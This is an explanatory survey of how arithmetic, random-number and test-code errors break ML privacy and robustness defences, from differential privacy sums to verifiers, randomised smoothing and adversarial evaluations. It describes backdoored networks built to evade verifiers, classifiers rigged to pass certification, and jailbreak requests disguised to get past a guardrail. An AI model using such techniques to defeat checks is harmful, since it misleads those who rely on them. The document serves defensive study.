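Integers can overflow. An 8-bit counter holds values from 0 to 255 and returns to 0 when a program adds 1 to 255. If 256 people each contribute 0 or 1, the sensitivity, which is the most one person can change the total, should be 1. But if the first 255 people all contribute 1, the last person's answer decides whether the total is 255 or 0. A 64-bit counter overflows only at very large totals, but users often choose how large each record may be, and large records can reach those totals. Casacuberta and colleagues give an example with 131,073 records in which the true sensitivity is more than 65,000 times the assumed one.

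A single floating-point rounding can make a total far more sensitive to one record than assumed. Suppose 1,025 records must each lie between two limits that are neighbouring doubles. Replacing one record should change the total by no more than the gap between those limits. But the total is about a thousand times larger than any record, and neighbouring doubles at that size are 1,024 times further apart. For suitable limits, the total rounds down if the last record is at the lower limit and up if it is at the upper one, so the two totals differ by 1,024 times the assumed sensitivity.

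Adding the same records in a different order can cause the same problem. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, not every whole number above 2²⁴ can be represented exactly. A program that adds 2²⁴ ones and then 2²³ twos gets 2²⁵. If it adds the twos first, it reaches 2²⁴, and the total stays there because each 1 added afterwards is lost to rounding.

If a program understates the sensitivity by a factor of $c$, its privacy guarantee weakens from ε to $c$ε. In one test of a sum with a claimed ε of 0.5, Casacuberta and colleagues identified the right dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs.

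The researchers acknowledge that such datasets are unlikely to occur naturally, but an attacker may be able to create them. Some query systems let an analyst specify a calculation to run on each record before summing the results. The analyst can use this calculation to turn ordinary records into the troublesome values and make one person's secret determine which of the two totals comes out. The risk is smaller when an organisation publishes a fixed set of statistics and takes no outside queries. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that an attacker who can choose the loss function could attack DP-SGD in a similar way, especially in the low-precision formats common in machine learning.

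Most of the repairs are simple. If the number of records is public, the program can check beforehand that the largest possible total fits the number format. For fractional data, it can convert each value to a whole number of small units, sum them, add whole-number noise and then convert back. Rounding in the last step is harmless because the result is already private. Mironov suggested Kahan summation, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating, but it does not help in the example with 1,025 records, where the problem comes from a single rounding of the final total.

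### Wrong answers inside a certified radius

Robustness certificates have the same weakness, and it is easiest to see in a linear classifier. This computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from an input $x$, a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and gives one of two answers depending on the sign of the score. Moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the score by at most $t\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, and a move straight along the weights achieves this maximum. The answer is therefore safe up to the distance at which the score can reach zero:

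$$R = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If $w$ = (3, 4), $b$ = 0 and $x$ = (0, 2), the score is 8 and $\|w\|$ is 5, so $R$ is 1.6. But the double-precision number nearest to 1.6 is about 1.60000000000000009, so the computed certificate extends slightly past the boundary, into a region where the classifier gives the other answer.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) built a search for inputs in this region. It moves from the original input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries nearby floating-point values. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 input values, the search succeeded against just over 50% of the models, although under the theorem it should never succeed. The rate levels off there because the computed radius is too large only about half the time.

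That figure depends on how the researchers measured the change to the input. They first computed its length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can itself round down. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%.

Jin and colleagues tested neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a network robust within a given distance. They found an altered image that the network misclassified, measured its distance from the original and checked whether the verifier would certify that distance. On an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits, a verifier that solves an optimisation problem wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%. All the neural network tests used the looser way of measuring distance. They also report violations for randomised smoothing, but did not separate rounding errors from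 the sampling error that method permits.

An error of this size is of little practical use to someone altering a photograph. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the altered image was 333.6087764918924 away. Anyone who can make that change can make a slightly larger one that falls outside the certified radius. As of 2022, Jin and colleagues also knew of no certified defence in deployment. A tiny error can be enough to break a privacy guarantee, however, because the attacker reads the low-order bits directly and can learn from them whether a person is in the data.

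Subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius does not work for all models. The researchers constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, although this was a tiny fraction of the radius, which was above 10¹⁶.

Interval arithmetic gives a bound that holds for any model. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers succeeded 0% of the time. Jin and colleagues tested the defence only on linear classifiers and left neural network verifiers to later work.

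### Verifying the network that actually runs

Interval arithmetic bounds the answer that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so its answer can lie outside those bounds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing the same type of network layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and found that the rounding errors generally differed. They searched for violations of the robustness guarantee separately in each implementation. Their method had to adjust a test image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, whereas Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered images.

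Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. To show the difference, they hid backdoors in a digit classifier, triggered by the machine running it instead of by the input. One backdoor computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

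Three other backdoors depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³, which gives 512. If the machine starts with 2⁵³ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers the wrong behaviour. With the easiest to detect, processing 10 images at a time instead of 1 on a graphics processor raised the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

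The researchers ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. A verifier passed if it never certified a backdoored network as robust on the first 100 test images.

| Verifiers | Precision backdoor | Easiest order backdoor | Middle order backdoor | Hardest order backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

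Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the middle backdoor to luck, such as a verifier happening to add the numbers in an order that revealed the backdoor or using wider bounds than it needed.

Such a network is a risk to a buyer who accepts a model from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has approved it, a case that Jia and Rinard describe. The supplier can choose the weights and may know what hardware the buyer uses, and the resulting failure makes nearly every answer wrong. A company that verifies its own models against small changes to their inputs can fairly object that nobody would train such a network by accident, and that the hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

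A verifier is sound for the deployed system only if it accounts for the precision, rounding rules and order of every operation, and computes its bounds in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then sufficient if the system always adds in that order. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible result. They do not offer a verifier that does this, and they suspect that finding the extreme results is computationally intractable in general. A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by running the network in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits, and verifying that version.

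## Random number generators in machine learning defences

The proofs for differential privacy and randomised smoothing assume truly random noise, but programs usually get it from a pseudorandom number generator. Even if the arithmetic is exact and the sensitivity is correct, the defence fails when an attacker can predict the generator's output or change its distribution.

### From a seed to a noise value

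A generator keeps an internal state, initially set by the seed. At each step it updates the state and outputs a block of bits, often 64. NumPy converts these evenly spread numbers into Gaussian noise with the ziggurat method, which divides the region under the bell curve into strips of equal area. Eight bits of each 64-bit number choose the strip, one sets the sign, and most of the rest set the position within the strip.

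Scientists running simulations need random numbers with the right statistics, and they want to be able to repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed. For security, the numbers must also be unpredictable. According to Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, an observer of a cryptographically secure generator must not be able to predict the next bit from the earlier ones or work back from the output to the internal state. Statistical tests check neither condition, and the digits of π pass these tests even though anyone can compute them.

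An attacker can recover the whole state of the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, from 624 consecutive outputs. PCG64, the default in NumPy, is harder to break, but Holohan cites an attack that recovered the state of a PCG generator in 20,000 hours of processor time. Dahiya and colleagues nevertheless describe PCG64 as cryptographically secure, and it passes the NIST tests. These attacks do not apply directly to privacy software, because an attacker who sees only noisy statistics has less information than one who sees the generator's raw output.

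Guessing the seed can be easier. Suppose a hospital adds Laplace noise to twenty patient counts and publishes the results. For each possible seed, an attacker can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the published figures. The right seed leaves twenty whole numbers, which a wrong seed will almost never do. The attacker then has the exact counts, however small the privacy parameter ε was. A secure generator does not prevent this if the seed has few possible values. Holohan warns that an attacker can search all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed, and that people who choose seeds by hand favour 0, 1, 42 and 1234.

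### How lopsided noise inflates a certificate

Randomised smoothing counts how often a model gives its most frequent answer on noisy copies of an input and turns that count into a certified radius. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the radius was about 0.64. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 in every value, or a much larger change in a few.

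The count is meaningful only if the noise is equally likely to point in every direction. If all the noise is positive, every noisy copy is brighter than the original. A slightly darker photograph might change the model's answer, but the program never tests one, so it overestimates $p_A$ and reports too large a radius.

### Changing one bit in 64

Dahiya and colleagues produced lopsided noise by altering PCG64. In the strongest version, they cleared the sign bit of every number, which made all the noise positive. They also tried clearing one in five of the sign bits that were 1, and halving the strip number in one of every five outputs, which moves the noise closer to zero. They certified 500 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and compared the radii with those from the original generator.

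| Change to the generator | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images with radius overstated by more than 1.5 times | Million-bit streams that passed NIST's frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 991 of 1,000 |
| Every sign bit cleared | 81 times | 28% | 0 of 1,000 |
| One in five set sign bits cleared | 18 times | 9% | 299 of 1,000 |
| One in five strip numbers halved | 6 times | 7% | 309 of 1,000 |

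The factor of 81 is the largest for any single image, and it comes from a version that NIST's tests easily detect in long streams. That version also produced wrong answers on 73 of the 374 images the model had previously classified correctly. The finding that NIST's tests miss the tampering applies to the two weaker versions, which were tested on shorter streams.

The frequency test counts ones and zeros, and NIST recommends running it on at least 100 bits. Clearing one in five of the set sign bits lowers the share of ones from 50% to about 49.84%. In 100 bits, chance alone typically moves the share by 5 percentage points, which hides the change. In a million bits, chance typically moves it by only 0.05 points. Dahiya and colleagues found that the pass rate fell clearly only above 100,000 bits.

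Testing the noise after it is converted to a bell curve is more direct. A standard normality test on 5,000 noise values detected the weaker sign-bit version but missed the strip-number version, which repeated tests caught. Dahiya and colleagues recommend that ML standards require several normality tests on about 100,000 values, as well as tests of the raw bits.

An overstated radius gives false confidence about images just outside the true radius. In the method's original evaluation on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, an attacker had a 17% chance of finding an altered image that fooled the model when allowed changes of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and a 53% chance at twice the radius. An attacker can also make the radius too small, so that the operator wastes computing time on more samples.

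### False certificates from an honest generator

Rounding can produce a false certificate even when nobody has tampered with the generator. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier for a single pixel value $x$ that uses a fixed number $a$:

$$F_a(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (x-a)+a=x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In exact arithmetic, the answer is always 1. On a computer, subtracting $a$ from $x$ and adding it back can lose the last few bits of $x$. If $x$ was made by adding noise to $a$, rounding has already removed those bits, so the answer is still 1. If $x$ was made by adding noise to 0, those bits are often still present and the calculation loses them, so the answer is not 1.

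With $a$ = 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of $a$ gave the answer 1. The program certified this answer within a radius of 1.26. That range includes 0, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 gave 1, so the smoothed classifier's answer there is 0. The proof relies on noisy copies of nearby inputs overlapping, but here the last few bits can be used to tell which input a copy came from. Mironov's attack on Laplace noise exploits a similar leak.

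Voráček and Hein extended the trick to whole images. Their classifier had a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, but a change of length 1 or less could make it misclassify each of them. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to pass a certification test on known images, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

The repair draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number instead of adding fractional noise to it, using random integers and a table of probabilities computed in advance with exact arithmetic. In the single-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches 0. With the repair, certifying a small image took 9.87 seconds, up from 9.82, when the program reused one set of noise for all images, but 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each. Reusing noise leaves each certificate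 valid, but any errors on different images are no longer independent.

Voráček and Hein found that the repaired and standard methods certified nearly the same share of images for the ordinary networks they tested. This suggests that rounding is mainly a danger when someone designs the classifier to exploit it, although they point out that failing to find a counterexample proves nothing. They could not reproduce the earlier attack on smoothing by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein. That attack tried many candidates and judged each by a majority vote, so its successes may have been due to chance. Voráček and Hein's repair still needs fair random bits, and they assumed in their experiments that PyTorch supplied them.

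### What the libraries use by default

Most machine-learning libraries do not use a secure generator for their privacy noise. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines 13 frameworks and libraries, including federated learning platforms, on which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server without handing over their data.

| Library | Default source of privacy noise | Secure generator |
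|---|---|---|
| Opacus | PyTorch's ordinary generators | available, off by default |
| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's ordinary generators; for noise on combined updates, a seed from the system clock | none |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's ordinary generators, with a seed from the user | none |
| FedML-AI | the Mersenne Twister, with a seed from the operating system | none |
| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow Privacy's routines, with a seed from the system clock | none |
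| Diffprivlib | the operating system's secure source when the user gives no seed | available |

The entry for Diffprivlib is based on Holohan's description of its design. The survey's text also describes the library as using the secure source of randomness, but the survey's summary table lists NumPy's ordinary generators as the default.

Opacus leaves its secure mode off by default because it is slower, and advises users to switch it on for the final training run. But secure mode depends on the torchcsprng package, which had received no updates since 2021 and did not readily work with current versions of PyTorch and Opacus, so Prabhu and colleagues had to build it from source. A user who follows the advice may therefore have to choose between the secure generator and recent security fixes.

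An ordinary random number generator is insecure even with a good seed. NumPy takes its default seed from the operating system's secure source, but an attacker who recovers the generator's state can still predict all its later output. The survey also reports that Keras, a programming layer that runs on top of several frameworks, uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. If so, anyone can reproduce the random choices of a program that keeps the default.

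The clock-based seeds are the clearest risk. In TensorFlow Federated, the server adds noise to the combined update before sending it back to the participants. It takes the first seed from its clock and increases it by a fixed rule each round. Suppose a malicious participant knows to within 10 seconds when the server started. If the clock counts microseconds, the number of possible seeds is

$$10\times 10^{6}=10^{7}\approx 2^{23.3},$$

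so the attacker has only about 23 bits to guess. A computer that checks a million seeds per second would finish in 10 seconds, whereas a random 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. One correct guess exposes the noise in every later round, because the attacker knows how the seed changes. Prabhu and colleagues present this as a calculation and do not report carrying out the attack. The weakness resembles the one in Debian's generator.

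Few of the libraries check that their noise has the right distribution. Most only check that the same seed gives the same output, or that values lie within the expected range. Only JAX Privacy tests its Gaussian noise statistically. TensorFlow tests two other distributions, and only when used with Keras. PyTorch's statistical tests cover a module that its training functions do not use.

The survey describes the libraries as they stood in early 2026. Prabhu and colleagues informed the developers before publication, so later releases may differ, and a team needs to check the defaults of the version it runs.

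### Why privacy audits miss a predictable generator

A privacy audit compares how often each output appears on two neighbouring datasets. A predictable generator with good statistics produces the same frequencies as a secure one, so the audit finds no difference between the generators. But for an attacker who knows the seed, each dataset leads to exactly one output, and if the two outputs differ, no finite ε bounds the privacy loss.

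Prabhu and colleagues confirmed this with Delta-Siege, an auditing tool, which they ran on the Gaussian noise in Opacus. They used six privacy settings with ten runs each, and switched the secure generator and the protection against floating-point attacks on and off. Adding up their results gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the tool reported a violation:

| | Secure generator | Ordinary generator |
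|---|---|---|
| With floating-point protection | 36 | 32 |
| Without floating-point protection | 59 | 60 |

Changing the generator made almost no difference. The secure generator did not remove the floating-point flaw, and the audit did not flag the ordinary generator. The researchers did not investigate why violations remained with both protections on. Re:cord-play, the testing tool described earlier, also fails to detect an insecure generator, because it saves the noise from one run and replays it in the next. A library therefore needs a separate review of its generator and seeds, whatever its audit results.

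### Replacing the generator at run time

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to protect programs without waiting for each library's developers to change their code. It searches a library's source code for every function that depends, directly or indirectly, on a few basic random functions. Python allows functions to be replaced in memory, so when the program starts, RNGGuard replaces those basic functions, and everything that calls them uses the new versions. The user only has to import RNGGuard before the other libraries.

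In its static mode, RNGGuard supplies seeds from the operating system and uses a secure generator for privacy noise. In its dynamic mode, it also tests samples of 100 random values while the program runs, and warns if a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Even a perfect generator will trigger that warning in about one test in 100, and a sample this small can miss a slight distortion. The tests cannot detect whether an attacker can predict the numbers, so the privacy protection comes from replacing the generator.

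The researchers measured the slowdown by training a small image classifier on one graphics processor. Static mode increased the time for ordinary training by 47%, from 15 to 22 seconds per pass through the data, and for private training by 16.5%. Dynamic mode slowed training much more. In one set of measurements, a pass of private training took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with every sample tested. Running the tests alongside the training reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108, still about twice the original time.

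To test whether RNGGuard could detect tampering, the researchers changed a function that sets a network's starting weights so that it returned uniformly distributed values instead of Gaussian ones. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the Gaussian distribution. The researchers evaluated it mainly on PyTorch and Opacus, and also applied it to FedML-AI. Because RNGGuard runs inside the same Python program as the libraries it protects, an attacker who controls that program could presumably disable it.

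### Speed and repeatability

Developers who leave secure generators off usually cite speed. Holohan reports examples in which a secure generator takes up to 200 times as long per byte as an ordinary one, and others in which the difference is only 50%. The amount of randomness needed can also matter. The US Census Bureau estimated that it needed 90 terabytes of random bytes for its 2020 release. But the 16.5% overhead of RNGGuard's static mode suggests that generating noise is only part of the work of training a model. Starting weights and random image crops can still come from a fast generator. DP-SGD needs a secure generator for the noise and also for choosing the records in each batch, because the privacy proof assumes that the attacker does not know which records were chosen.

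Repeatability is harder to reconcile with security, because an attacker who obtains the seed used to reproduce the noise can remove it. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, recommend that developers never write seeds into the code, read them from configuration files or save them. They also require parallel generators to use different seeds. If two machines add identical noise to two totals, anyone who sees both results can subtract one from the other and learn the exact difference between the true totals.

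Researchers still need seeds to find bugs and reproduce published experiments. Holohan's solution is to let users supply a seed for tests on non-sensitive data, and to use the operating system's secure source by default, so that developers get repeatable noise only by deliberate choice. With this approach, nobody can rerun a real release to check its exact output, so reviewers have to test the same code with a seed on artificial data.

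*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes how a team replaced an insecure random number generator before publishing data based on real birth records. The team's software for creating synthetic data relied on the C language's standard generator, so the team switched to the secure one in Windows. It used Python's secure random number module for the other differentially private steps, including the random choice of settings.

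### How realistic is tampering?

An attacker who can alter NumPy could also steal the training data or change the model directly, but tampering with noise is easier to hide because the altered software continues to work and few users test its random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues concede that their attack assumes a powerful adversary, but point to a precedent. In the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency pushed for a standard to include a generator called Dual EC. Researchers soon suspected a backdoor, yet the security company RSA made Dual EC the default in its encryption library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed an agency programme to weaken encryption standards covertly.

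Tampering is also easier when the operator does not control the noise. A customer who asks a cloud service to certify a model has to trust the service to generate the noise honestly, and a company that certifies its own product has a motive to cheat. An attacker needs much less to exploit a predictable seed. In the TensorFlow Federated example, an ordinary participant can begin guessing the seed with only the shared updates and an estimate of when the server started.

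## Errors in the code that tests defences

Most published defences against adversarial examples come without a proof. Their designers attack the defended model themselves and report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. A bug that stops the attack from finding inputs that fool the model raises robust accuracy, so the result looks the same as one from a strong defence. Such bugs can go unnoticed for a long time because developers have little reason to look for mistakes when the score is good. Likewise, a statistical privacy audit may find no leak because of a bug in its own code.

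### How a gradient attack works

Testers usually assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and the details of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard method, projected gradient descent. Where training changes the model's parameters to reduce the error, the attack leaves them alone and follows the gradient to change the picture so that the error rises. If $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps, $y$ the correct answer, $L$ the loss and α the step size, one step is

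$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\bigl(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The program moves every pixel by α in that direction. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the test allows. For small colour photographs, this limit is commonly 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The program may repeat these steps a thousand times.

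The search fails when the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, even if some picture within the limit would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has several common causes:

- A step in the model has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it is. A change to 0.66 would have survived the rounding.
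- The defence is random. If it adds fresh noise each time, a gradient from a single run may point the wrong way.
- The output is saturated. A classifier's last step, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. When one score is far above the others, its probability is so close to 1 that small changes to the picture barely affect the loss.
- A number underflows, which means that it is too small for the computer to store and becomes zero. The gradient can then become zero as well.

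Attackers can get past a rounding step with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The program rounds as usual when it computes the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. If the defence uses randomness, attackers can average the gradient over many runs. If the softmax saturates or underflows, they can use a loss based on the raw scores.

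### Two surveys of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None had certificates, and their designers claimed that they withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, a design flaw that the original tests were too weak to reveal. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples. It kept an accuracy of 47% on small photographs under attack, and its designers had already run all the checks for hidden gradients that the researchers recommend.

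Developers then turned to adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they took from three leading conferences, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adjusting it for their own. In other cases they had chosen the wrong loss function, so even maximising it perfectly might not have produced an image that fooled the model. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

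### Underflow in ballot classifiers

Gradients can also vanish in models with no added defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a US paper ballot. They tested whether a malicious printing company could print bubbles that look empty to voters but count as votes. The standard attack failed against several of their networks. In one of these, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 such bubbles they tried.

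The cause was floating-point arithmetic. For one marked bubble, a ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "not marked". The probability of "not marked" should have been

$$\frac{e^{-48.582}}{e^{49.218}+e^{-48.582}} \approx 3.4\times10^{-43}.$$

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps its full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the result came out as 0. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient at the raw scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here that was (1, 0) − (1, 0), which is zero, so the gradient was also zero for every pixel. A similar bubble had scores of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave a second probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That was enough for the attack to proceed, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

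Mahmood and colleagues avoided softmax by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two raw scores. The table shows the ResNet-20's robust accuracy under the same attack with each loss.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 64/255 | No effective limit (255/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
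| Clear marks only | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Borderline marks included | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Borderline marks included | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have called the first network perfectly robust, even against an attacker free to replace the whole picture.

A much smaller error in the score could matter in an election. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries an altered bubble and one in ten is misread, the leading candidate can end up half a point behind. That misreading rate corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90%, which would be excellent in most research on image classifiers. The study used common network types rather than the software in real voting machines, and printing and scanning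 the ballots weakened the attacks considerably.

Researchers who found gradient masking in undefended classifiers believed they were the first to see it there. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in models where it is also unexpected, because they contain no rounding or other non-differentiable step.

### Sabre and its one-line errors

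Sabre is a defence that filters adversarial noise out of an image before classification. Diallo and Patras presented it in *Sabre* (2024) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Carlini, a co-author of both surveys, broke the defence and described how in an essay, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, and a technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

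The code that tested Sabre applied backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to Sabre's filter. BPDA is meant for steps without a usable gradient, but the filter had a usable gradient, which the test code replaced with a poor approximation. When Carlini changed a single line to remove BPDA, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version. It added a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. The attack now needed BPDA, because rounding hides the gradient, but the test code did not apply it to this step. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time. This attack succeeded only partly on MNIST digits. The usual limit on changes to an MNIST pixel is 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At that limit, the rounding step turns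 every pixel value into 0 or 1, which cancels any permitted change to a pixel that was fully black or white.

The designers said another fix was coming. Carlini waited six weeks for the code, then published his findings on 6 May 2024. A third version, with about 300 lines of changes, arrived later that month, and he broke it by disabling one line. Carlini's technical paper, last revised on 1 July, covers a fourth version, which he also broke. By his account, Diallo and Patras left the extra components out of their paper for lack of space and did not consider them fundamental. He replied that if Sabre fails without a component, the paper should have described it.

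Diallo and Patras reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. No pixel is further than 0.5 from mid-grey, so that attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. The model then gives the same answer for every picture, and with ten digits to choose from it will be right about 10% of the time. The reviewers could have worked out that the reported accuracy was too high without running any code. Carlini and others had already published this argument twice.

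The paper also reported that Sabre was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack. Sabre's designers explained that the defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini replied that leaving the picture unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. He found a similar error in a paper from the previous year's conference. That paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, even though a change of 1.0 is enough to replace any picture with any other.

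### An attack that exceeded its limit

A bug can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In November 2024, four researchers, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported reducing the robust accuracy of a new defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" to nearly zero. This defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes errors that one of the defence's designers found in the attack code.

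The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of that round. But each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes added up. Fort measured changes of up to 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255, which would overwhelm the picture. The attack's lead author accepted the finding on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

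The attackers then corrected their code and worked with a second group that had been testing the same defence. Their joint paper is Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They tested the defence on 100 pictures from each of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each row of the table from the fourth onwards adds a technique to the row above.

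| Attack, limited to 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard test package | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

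The original conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, because the defence keeps some robustness but far less than AutoAttack had indicated. In his note, Fort reported a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 against properly limited attacks. He used a stronger model than the attackers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but even 20% is less than half of the 48% in the original evaluation.

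Fort also questioned whether every successful attack reveals a mistake. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible answers, and most people chose the same wrong answer as the model, such as "road" for a picture of a house. If a change of 8/255 alters what people see, counting the model's answer as an error is unfair. But two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their altered pictures resembled the new class.

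### Which component refused the request

Tests of language models can give wrong results even when the attack works. Operators often add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs. The model also refuses some harmful requests because of its own training. Test reports usually credit the guardrail with both its own refusals and the model's.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted refusals by a guardrail separately from refusals by the model it protects. When a guardrail of the type they studied blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. They counted exact copies of that message as the guardrail's refusals, and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. They tested WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two openly available models that accept both text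 and pictures. Each test used 100 harmful requests that the attacker had disguised in one of two ways.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

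In the first case, the guardrail and the model read different inputs, which is a weakness of the deployed system. The third case is a testing error, because a guardrail in real use never sees the undisguised request. This error lowered the attacker's measured success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%.

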